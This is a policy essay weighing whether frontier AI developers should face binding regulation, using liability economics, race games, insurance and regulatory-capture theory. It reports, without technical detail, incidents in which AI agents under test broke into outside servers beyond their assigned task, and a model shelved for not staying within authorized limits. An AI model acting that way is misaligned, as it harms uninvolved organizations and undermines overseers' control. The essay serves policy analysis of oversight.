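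So five events are enough to change a loosely held view substantially, but they would change a firmer one much less. An observer who expected 0.2 events a year, based on the equivalent of 50 years of experience (shape 10, rate 50), would raise that estimate only to 15 ÷ 51, or about 0.3. Nobody has that much experience with a technology this new, so the looser starting point seems more reasonable.

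The result also depends on what counts as one breach. Counting each company's disclosure once gives three events instead of five, and an expected rate of about 0.7. Adding AISI's 19 actions gives 24 events and a rate of about 4.2. The formula also assumes that breaches occur independently, but all three of Anthropic's incidents happened in one contractor's environment with unintended internet access, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated breaches would.

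The calculation leaves out severity. The Medicare breach, which exposed statistics and file names, counts as much as an attack that shut down a hospital would. Expected yearly harm is the rate multiplied by the average harm per breach. If rare disasters account for most of that average, five fairly mild events provide very little evidence about it.

Voluntary disclosure distorts the count in both directions. The public hears only about the breaches that companies find and disclose. If there had been one breach a year all along, and the share found and disclosed had risen from a fifth to all of them, the public would have seen the same jump from 0.2 to 1 with no increase in danger. This may be part of what happened, since Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public. But a company that never searches adds nothing to the count, however its agents behave. The law firm Lowenstein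 cautioned that "Two lab disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern", but added that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

More testing also inflates the count. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, so ten times as many runs of the same kind would probably produce about 60, even if the models were no more dangerous. AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or about 8 percent, in a single challenge with internet access and the filters off. The two rates are not comparable because the conditions differed so much. To track whether agents are becoming more or less dangerous, a regulator would need companies to report the number of runs, the conditions, and what went wrong.

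## Why might frontier developers need regulating?

The 2026 incidents did little lasting damage, so the case for binding rules depends mostly on whether developers have strong enough reasons to prevent something worse. There are four main arguments that they don't. First, outsiders suffer much of the harm when an AI system goes wrong. Second, a developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Third, a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Fourth, developers know things about the danger that nobody else can check.

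### Who is asking for binding rules

On October 13, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking. The signatories include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group considers voluntary commitments inadequate and wants frontier models to start out cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would have to report every containment failure to the new body, which would eventually make the reports public, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

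Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies themselves see a good chance that superintelligence would end human life, and he compared building it to "playing Russian roulette". If anything, the comparison understates the danger he describes, since a roulette player risks only his own life. But the odds are executives' opinions rather than measurements. Dario Amodei, for example, puts the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four.

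Nat Purser argues that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. She works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said after questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December that his conduct showed why Congress must pass laws. Nvidia sells chips, so his conduct is indirect evidence about the companies that train models. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Republican Senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have helped lead the push for action. He sees signs of large majorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches".

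LeCun did not sign the scientists' letter. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Rules may still be needed even if he is right, because governments regulate aircraft and bridges on account of engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems. Her argument is against more European rules, and it depends on binding rules already existing.

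The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, is the broadest review of the evidence. It uses research published before December 2025, so it predates the incidents. It supports most of the premises below, though it often qualifies them with "may".

### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the expense against its own expected losses. If outsiders would bear most of the harm, the developer stops spending when another dollar on safety would still save society more than a dollar.

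This argument assumes that AI systems harm people other than the developer and its customers, and that the developer doesn't pay for that harm. The first premise is well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose faces appear in sexual images that others made with AI. The 2026 incidents also fit, because agents reached the servers of Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare agency during work that neither organization had requested.

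The second premise is less certain. Victims can sue, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, and the business that ran it may all share responsibility. According to the same review, it is unclear how well existing liability law will work in such cases.

Defenders of the market reply that customers and reputation already punish carelessness. Cristian Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that how well this works depends on who gets hurt. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the paper. Markets are fairly good at discouraging small accidents that affect customers, because a business can switch suppliers if an AI agent deletes its files, but they do much less to discourage accidents that hurt people who aren't customers.

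A big enough accident would frighten customers as well. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected developers to work hard to avoid the backlash from an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. But Trout points out that such an accident would damage the whole industry. The company responsible would bear only part of the loss, and careful companies would suffer for a rival's mistake. Reputation also suffers only when the public finds out, so developers have much less reason to look for unnoticed accidents, like the breaches that two of Anthropic's victims had missed, than to avoid spectacular ones.

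Externalities can also be good. If AI speeds up medical research, people who never paid the developer will benefit, and a rule that delays the research leaves them worse off. So the argument supports making developers account for harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show how strict the rules should be.

### A catastrophe the developer cannot pay for

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would create $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. They therefore take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions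 in losses.

Suppose a frontier developer worth $50 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A precaution costing $1 billion would cut the probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected benefit to society is:

(1% − 0.5%) × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only:

(1% − 0.5%) × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

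Society would gain five times what the precaution costs, but the developer would get back only a quarter of the cost, so it would not take the precaution even if courts worked perfectly.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than $200 billion, as the largest companies may well be. Anthropic went public in November in the biggest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. However, a company's share price would collapse after a catastrophe, leaving less for victims, who might also lose in court. If they had a one-in-four chance of winning, even a developer worth $400 billion would save only $0.5 billion in expected liability by taking the precaution.

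These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence law, a developer that took proper care pays nothing, so taking the precaution would remove its liability. The developer would then compare the $1 billion cost with the full 1 percent chance of losing everything it has, and would take the precaution if the company were worth more than $100 billion. Shavell also finds that, in general, a negligence rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. The rule also requires a court to know which precautions were proper.

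The probabilities are guesses, but the gap between the company's interest and society's does not depend on getting them right. Society gains from the $1 billion precaution if it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, while the developer gains only if it cuts the risk by more than 2 points. If the reduction is between those figures, the developer skips a precaution that would benefit society.

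The objection is stronger against particular rules. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, a law requiring the precaution would impose $1 billion in costs to prevent $0.5 billion of expected harm. And if the worst realistic accident cost $50 billion, the developer could pay for it and the problem would disappear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting may leave people exposed.

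Mandatory insurance would give the developer a financial reason to take the precaution, provided that the insurer can check whether it has done so. With $1 trillion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would save $5 billion by spending $1 billion. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays at $10 billion either way and the developer has no financial reason to be careful. This could be worse than having no insurance, because the developer no longer stands to lose its own $50 billion.

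| Arrangement | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0.5B | $1.25B | No |
| Full insurance, insurer can check | $10B | $6B | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot check | $10B | $11B | No |
| Safety rule with an expected penalty of $1B | $1.5B | $1.25B | Yes |

Cover of $1 trillion would be hard to find, and insurance policies usually exclude catastrophes of this kind. In this example, though, slightly more than $150 billion of insurance, added to the developer's own $50 billion, would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) identified another problem with requiring full cover, which is that it shuts out anyone who cannot afford the premium, including some whose work would do more good than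 harm. A start-up worth $3 billion could not pay a $5 billion premium, however useful its model was.

Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes. A specialized insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual company that the developers own together, which would give them reason to watch one another. Developers could not use an insurer that they own individually, because the risk would stay with them. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout uses nuclear power as a model and describes mandatory insurance as an aid to regulation, not a substitute for it.

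A safety rule is more direct because it requires the precaution. The expected penalty for ignoring it must exceed $0.75 billion, the precaution's net cost to the developer. Some current proposals would impose less. Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a single violation lasting a year would cost $365 million. Prosecutors could charge several violations, and criminal penalties can deter executives when the company can't pay a large enough fine, but even large statutory fines can be much smaller than the cost of safety work.

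A safety rule also leaves the developer too willing to go ahead. Even after it takes the precaution, the expected harm is $5 billion, of which the developer faces $0.25 billion. It will therefore build any system that earns it more than $1.25 billion, although the full expected cost is $6 billion. Insurance handles this better because the developer pays for the remaining risk through its premium.

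### The race

Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks, and called the delay "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A participant in the expert survey predicted that companies would release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".

A simple game shows why frontier developers might need regulating. It simplifies the model in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) and uses invented numbers. Two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, which goes to whoever finishes first. Safety work costs $5 billion and takes time, so a careless developer always beats a careful one. If both are careful or both are careless, they have equal chances of winning. If the winner was careless, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster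 that destroys the prize.

If both are careful, each expects half of $100 billion, minus the $5 billion it spends on safety, or $45 billion. If only one is careless, it expects 80 percent of $100 billion, or $80 billion, and its rival loses the $5 billion it spent on safety. If both are careless, each expects half of that $80 billion, or $40 billion. The tables list A's expected profit first, in billions of dollars.

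| No rule | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 45, 45 | −5, 80 |
| **A is careless** | 80, −5 | 40, 40 |

Developer A earns more by being careless, whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and earn $40 billion each, though each would have earned $45 billion if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each would profit by breaking it.

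Now suppose a regulator catches careless developers half the time and stops them before they finish.

| Half of careless developers caught | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 45, 45 | 45, 40 |
| **A is careless** | 40, 45 | 30, 30 |

Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, the regulator has to catch about 44 percent of careless developers, and if it catches fewer, the law may have no effect. Bova and colleagues likewise treat the detection rate as a crucial measure of whether such a system works.

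The race between developers is not always a good argument for regulation. In the game, if carelessness carried less than a 10 percent chance of disaster, both developers would earn more by skipping safety together. They would then have no shared interest in a safety rule, and the case for one would rest on harm to outsiders, which the tables leave out. Bova and colleagues also warn that when the risk is low and caution takes a lot of time, regulation can slow companies down for little benefit.

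The same rule fails if B is a foreign company outside the regulator's reach, because B stays careless. A then loses $5 billion if it is careful, but expects to make $20 billion if it is careless and hopes to escape detection. A harsher penalty could force A to be careful, but B would then win the market, and there would still be a 20 percent chance of disaster, caused by B instead of A.

Foreign competition is the best objection to the race argument, but the objection assumes that careless developers always win. If a developer is six months ahead, it can follow a rule that delays it by six weeks and still finish first. A country can also set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, as the EU does with American ones, though it can't easily control a model that a foreign company uses only in-house. Foreign competition is a serious argument against long mandatory pauses, but many precautions,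 such as properly sealing tests, take almost no time. Anthropic could have checked whether its contractor's test environment was connected to the internet without giving China or anyone else an advantage.

It remains unclear how strong the race is in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that invest heavily in safety "may face" a competitive disadvantage, and governments may hold back if they think other countries will not adopt similar measures. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without being forced to. Its shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of the announcement, though they were recovering from a fall the week before. One day's trading is also weak evidence of how much losing the race would hurt a company.

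### What only the developer knows

Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests. They also have models more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot repeat the work to check it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this premise more firmly than it supports the others, but accepts that companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as security.

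This secrecy weakens every other pressure on developers to act safely. Customers can't reward safety they can't see, and victims may not know whom to sue. Voluntarily giving outsiders access to models helps, but a government can block it. Until October, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA.

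But a regulator lacks the same information. If officials don't know what makes a model dangerous, they may require expensive paperwork and miss the real problem. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits and rules: differences in knowledge, whether the company could pay, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the developer's better knowledge favors liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the party that knows most. The developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe and its good chance of escaping a lawsuit favor regulation.

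Sometimes the developer doesn't have this information either. Nobody can yet give solid, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behavior. OpenAI's unnoticed message board showed that a rule requiring developers to share information also needs to require them to look for it.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that elected governments decide what outcomes they want, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents, and that licensed private regulators compete to find ways of achieving them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would check the regulators' results but would not need to write the technical rules itself. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which this system would regulate.

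How well these regulators work depends a lot on how they are paid. Bova and colleagues found that paying them a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch discourages them from investing in better tests, because developers behave well when they face a skilled regulator, who then catches nobody and earns nothing. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The FRONTIER Act's license penalty for verification organizations is similar.

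Officials can require a developer to report a break-in, keep its test records or let an outside tester in without understanding a model's inner workings. Judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act's adequacy test requires, takes far more expertise, and a regulator that starts there will probably get it wrong. The easier rules would also produce evidence for the harder ones and for the courts. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither lawsuits nor regulation alone produces the right level of care, because regulators know too little and companies can escape paying for the harm they cause. Using both generally works better, which supports combining them for frontier AI, where both problems exist.

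## Why might new regulation be the wrong response, and what would take its place?

Opponents of new rules for frontier developers disagree about why the rules would be a mistake. President Trump and Speaker Johnson worry mainly about falling behind China. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers know too little about new technologies to write good rules for them, and that general law is already adequate. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants oversight of frontier developers but doesn't trust a central government regulator to provide it, as he explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A person can hold any of these positions without believing that AI is harmless, and a good reply to one may not answer another.

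### Rules written too early

Dickinson sees a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, so their rules can lock in early designs and favor established companies. Agencies then struggle to correct the mistakes because issuing a new rule takes so many procedural steps that they avoid it.

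Compute thresholds show how this can happen. Ball points out that developers learned to make models much better at reasoning by adding training after the main training run. Many thresholds written before that discovery would have missed the resulting models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A threshold that only the largest companies reach today will also eventually cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The FRONTIER Act partly does this through its revenue and spending tests, but no official could lower its compute threshold if another new technique produced frontier models that fell below it.

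The objection is much weaker against rules that don't depend on how a model works. A duty to report a break-in, or to check that a test environment is sealed, would have made sense three years ago and probably still will in three more. Congress can also give a rule an expiry date to force a review. Dickinson himself accepts legal change if it is "rare, modest, and general". He has more reason to fear something like the FRONTIER Act's adequacy test, since nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well.

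Waiting for judges to develop the law has a drawback, because courts learn from cases, and cases usually arise only after someone has been harmed. That is acceptable for small harms, which courts and companies can learn from, but not for a catastrophe.

### Lost benefits and competition with China

A rule that delays a useful model also delays whatever people would have done with it. Suppose a new model would bring the public $40 billion a year in benefits beyond those of existing models, and a safety review holds it back for six weeks. The public loses:

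$40 billion × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ $4.6 billion

In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, cutting the probability by half a percentage point was worth $5 billion. A six-week review that achieved this would just about justify the delay. A six-month review would cost $20 billion in lost benefits, so it would have to cut the probability by at least 2 percentage points. These figures are invented, but it makes little sense to argue about "regulation" in general when incident reports delay almost nothing and licensing could take months.

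Some opponents of regulation argue that slowing AI development would weaken the United States relative to China, as well as forgo the technology's benefits. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," Johnson said in September, because the United States would lose its edge to China, according to KDLG. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that AI is vital to national interests. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress also describes a race with China, but he wants more public investment and mostly federal rules.

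Competition with China, like the race between developers, is mainly an argument against long mandatory pauses, and Johnson himself said that AI must be developed safely. Ball also uses the race with China to argue against lawsuits, because one bad court ruling could set American developers back by more than a month. People who oppose regulation because of China therefore have reason to worry about leaving everything to the courts.

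China also regulates its own AI developers. Hadfield and Clark describe Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI that date back to 2021. Under one technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Much of this regulation serves to control political speech, and some observers think it offers the Chinese public little real protection. China's example shows that a country can regulate AI and still compete, but it isn't evidence that China would match an American rule that slowed down the most capable models.

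### One regulator and many lobbies

Ball expects advanced AI to threaten the interests of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which include some of the most powerful lobbies in America. A single agency with broad authority over AI would give them all one place to ask for restrictions. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice from an AI system. The rule would protect their incomes, but they could present it as a safety measure. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly.

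He also doubts that an agency would do the job well. Congress has underfunded the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties often support those controls. Government agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly, and developers may not trust them with commercial secrets.

Congress could reduce the lobbying problem by keeping the agency's mandate narrow, since a regulator that deals only with catastrophic risk has little to offer a bar association. Ball relies on the same safeguard in his own plan, which includes a government commission without broad power to make rules. His point about money is harder to answer. Any system that needs competent public overseers, including Ball's, can fail because Congress won't fund them.

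### What existing law has done so far

An opinion article in Townhall, a conservative outlet, blames the Hugging Face attack on human failure and argues that laws on negligence, fraud, cybersecurity and product liability can already deal with many such problems. Ball agrees that developers almost certainly face liability for some harms already. But some existing laws began as new rules for a new technology. Dickinson uses one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking, though hacking would be much harder to prosecute without a law of that kind.

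Several government bodies and private groups have tried to apply existing law since the summer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies over the summer. The investigation became public on September 30, one day after the White House accord, as Ruberry noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

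On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic. An investigation is not an accusation, but it can still affect a company. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the inquiry might bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

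FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should answer for the harm their systems cause. He also said that records of the incidents showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That account is too simple for the Hugging Face case, where the outside investigators found that agents had recognized the attack as outside their assigned task. But Ferguson's view of who should pay doesn't depend on whether the agents were following instructions, because a developer can be careless in either case.

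Consumer protection law covers some of these events better than others. The FTC has used it against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The law also fits false claims about a product's safety. It fits less well when a company's internal test leads to an attack on another company's servers, and a law against deception can't do much about a developer that makes no promises about safety.

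Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack. It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

LASST's lawsuit faces two difficulties. The first is that nobody hacked LASST, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST claims it can sue because it spent its own staff time and resources on the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The second is that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against "knowingly" gaining or causing access to a computer without permission, although no person at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

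To address that problem, the group relies on a California statute that took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the statute bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The suit is weak support for the view that old law is enough, because it relies on a new law written for AI. But Dickinson might tolerate the statute, since it leaves the ordinary rules of liability in place.

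Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). If he wins, one judge will have imposed something close to the outside verification that Congress is still debating, so general law can be as intrusive as regulation and less predictable.

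The European Commission can apply a law written for AI, but so far it has moved no faster than the FTC. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The EU AI Act has exemptions for research, though the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk. An AI-specific law gives officials clearer duties to enforce, but it doesn't guarantee they will enforce them quickly.

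### Lawsuits and insurance

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to discover the harm, trace it to the developer, and prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. If the victim wins, the developer pays damages, and other companies take more care to avoid having to do the same. Product liability law can make the case easier, because the victim may be able to prove a defect in the product instead of carelessness.

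Ball finds many faults in this system. Most claims end in dismissal or settlement, so few set a precedent that other companies can follow. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Victims receive only about half of the money, compared with about 85 percent in a federal program for vaccine injuries.

Lawyers also prefer to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by a business using Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.

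Insurers can add day-to-day pressure by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more, but only if they can predict what courts will award. By the 1980s, American liability law had become so uncertain that vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day care providers struggled to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. AI developers could face the same problem if courts rule inconsistently on what developers owe.

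Neither lawsuits nor ordinary insurance can make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets and policy can cover. Courts can partly address this by making developers pay for small accidents that have the same cause as a large one. Suppose leaky test environments lead to ten break-ins a year, each costing the victims $5 million, and sealing the environments costs $30 million a year. If courts reliably awarded damages, the developer could spend $30 million to avoid $50 million in claims, which would also prevent any catastrophe the leaks might have caused. A court order to stop unsafe testing could have a similar effect.

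Relying on existing law works only if small accidents are common, costly and visible. The 2026 breaches mostly did not meet these conditions. Some catastrophes might also come without any small accidents first, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Damages alone cannot adequately deter a developer from causing that kind of harm, and this is the biggest gap in the case for relying on existing law.

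### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball's alternative gives developers a legal reward for submitting to private oversight. Congress or a state legislature would have to pass a law to set it up. It would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
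3. A developer that meets the standards gets immunity from tort claims (lawsuits for civil wrongs such as negligence) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses its immunity if it stops meeting the standards, or if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. If a private body neglects its work, the commission can withdraw its license, and every developer that the body certified loses its immunity.

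The last step gives developers a reason to avoid a lenient body, because a disaster at one company could end the protection of all that body's other clients. But if several leading developers used the same body, the commission might hesitate to impose such a drastic penalty.

Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue when a criminal defrauds them by phone. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model to refuse a criminal's request and can often monitor how people use it. Under Ball's plan, the certification standards would have to require these precautions, since victims could no longer sue developers for ordinary carelessness about misuse. Ball would accept a weaker version in which developers lose their immunity when deaths or damage exceed a certain level.

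The immunity would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. More than a year earlier, Ball had written that a developer should probably face liability if a model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, and his plan would still allow such claims. A private body could still require its members to isolate their tests properly, but a developer worried mainly about its own escaped agents would gain little legal protection by joining.

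The plan also relies on the threat of lawsuits to get developers to join, though Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year, and it faces a 2 percent annual chance of a $500 million judgment over misuse. Immunity is worth $10 million a year, so the developer stays out. If the chance is 10 percent, immunity is worth $50 million and joining makes sense. Developers that expect few lawsuits, or that couldn't pay a large judgment anyway, can stay outside the system, and they may be the ones that most need checking.

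### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets proposal, which inspired much of Ball's plan, avoids this problem by requiring developers to hire a licensed private regulator. Developers would not need immunity as an incentive, but the requirement makes the proposal a form of regulation.

Hadfield and Clark give the example of preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The panel would keep reassessing those companies and make its criteria more precise as it learned.

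Testing companies would then compete on price and efficiency. They should not be able to win business by being lenient, because that would put their licenses at risk. The arrangement also partly answers Dickinson's objection, since the law would set the goal and the methods could change. The same testing company could work in several countries, and each government would decide whether to license it.

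Hadfield and Clark accept, however, that two or three developers in a field would be too few customers for a market. The United States has about five main frontier developers. A testing company with two of them as clients might lose half its income if it failed one, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient.

They also cite two failures of private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the work. A regulatory market would need a government with the expertise to spot a bad private regulator and the will to close it down. It could reduce the public cost of regulation, but Congress would still have to pay for competent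 officials.

### The record of voluntary restraint

Johnson says that companies can slow down without the government telling them to, and some have done so. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In September it paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to AP. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic delayed training for six weeks in November. These decisions probably cost both companies money, and no statute required them.

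Promises to pause have been less reliable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge therefore no longer applies when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

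Anthropic's November delay came after it had dropped the pledge, which suggests that its willingness to pause depends more on its leaders' judgment at the time than on its policy. That counts in favor of its current leaders, but it gives the public nothing to rely on if they change their minds or lose their jobs. OpenAI's August pause came after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI alone decided how long it should last. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-policing, because it acted on its own tests before releasing the model.

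The threat of legal action may also have encouraged some of this restraint. In responding to the LASST suit, OpenAI has cited its slower development and the model it held back, according to National Law Review. It had announced both before LASST sued, so the suit itself can't have caused them, but OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of both companies separately pointed to their recent pauses while calling for stricter rules. They don't claim that their own restraint is enough. Even the Trump administration no longer lets companies decide whether to report safety incidents. A White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered all AI companies to report them immediately, according to Infobae. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring that order,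 whereas a statute could specify one.

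## How does an industry capture its own regulation?

Ball fears that lawyers, banks and other lobbies would make an AI regulator serve their own interests. An older worry is that the regulated companies would do so, and some critics accused frontier developers of attempting this when they called for regulation in September 2026. Companies can capture regulation in two ways. In *entry-barrier capture*, large firms obtain strict rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In *weakening capture*, firms obtain weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all. Expecting the first kind is a reason to oppose a new safety law, while expecting the second is a reason to make the law tougher.

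### Stigler's theory

University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have associated the idea with him ever since.

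A government can do four main things for an industry: pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, and fix prices. Stigler thought a politically powerful industry would usually rather keep out competitors than take cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it.

One of Stigler's examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline industry. From its creation in 1938 until Stigler wrote, the board allowed no new trunk lines (major long-distance carriers) to start up. Railroads used the law to limit competition from trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

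Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses very little. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, and suggested that the industry would have been as happy with half that sum in cash. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, the cost was about $25 each. If 100 companies had shared a gain of $2.5 billion equally, each would have received $25 million. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but a company will hire lobbyists to keep $25 million. Stigler took this point about small, compact groups from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Dickinson applies it to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, though he argues for this rather than measuring it.

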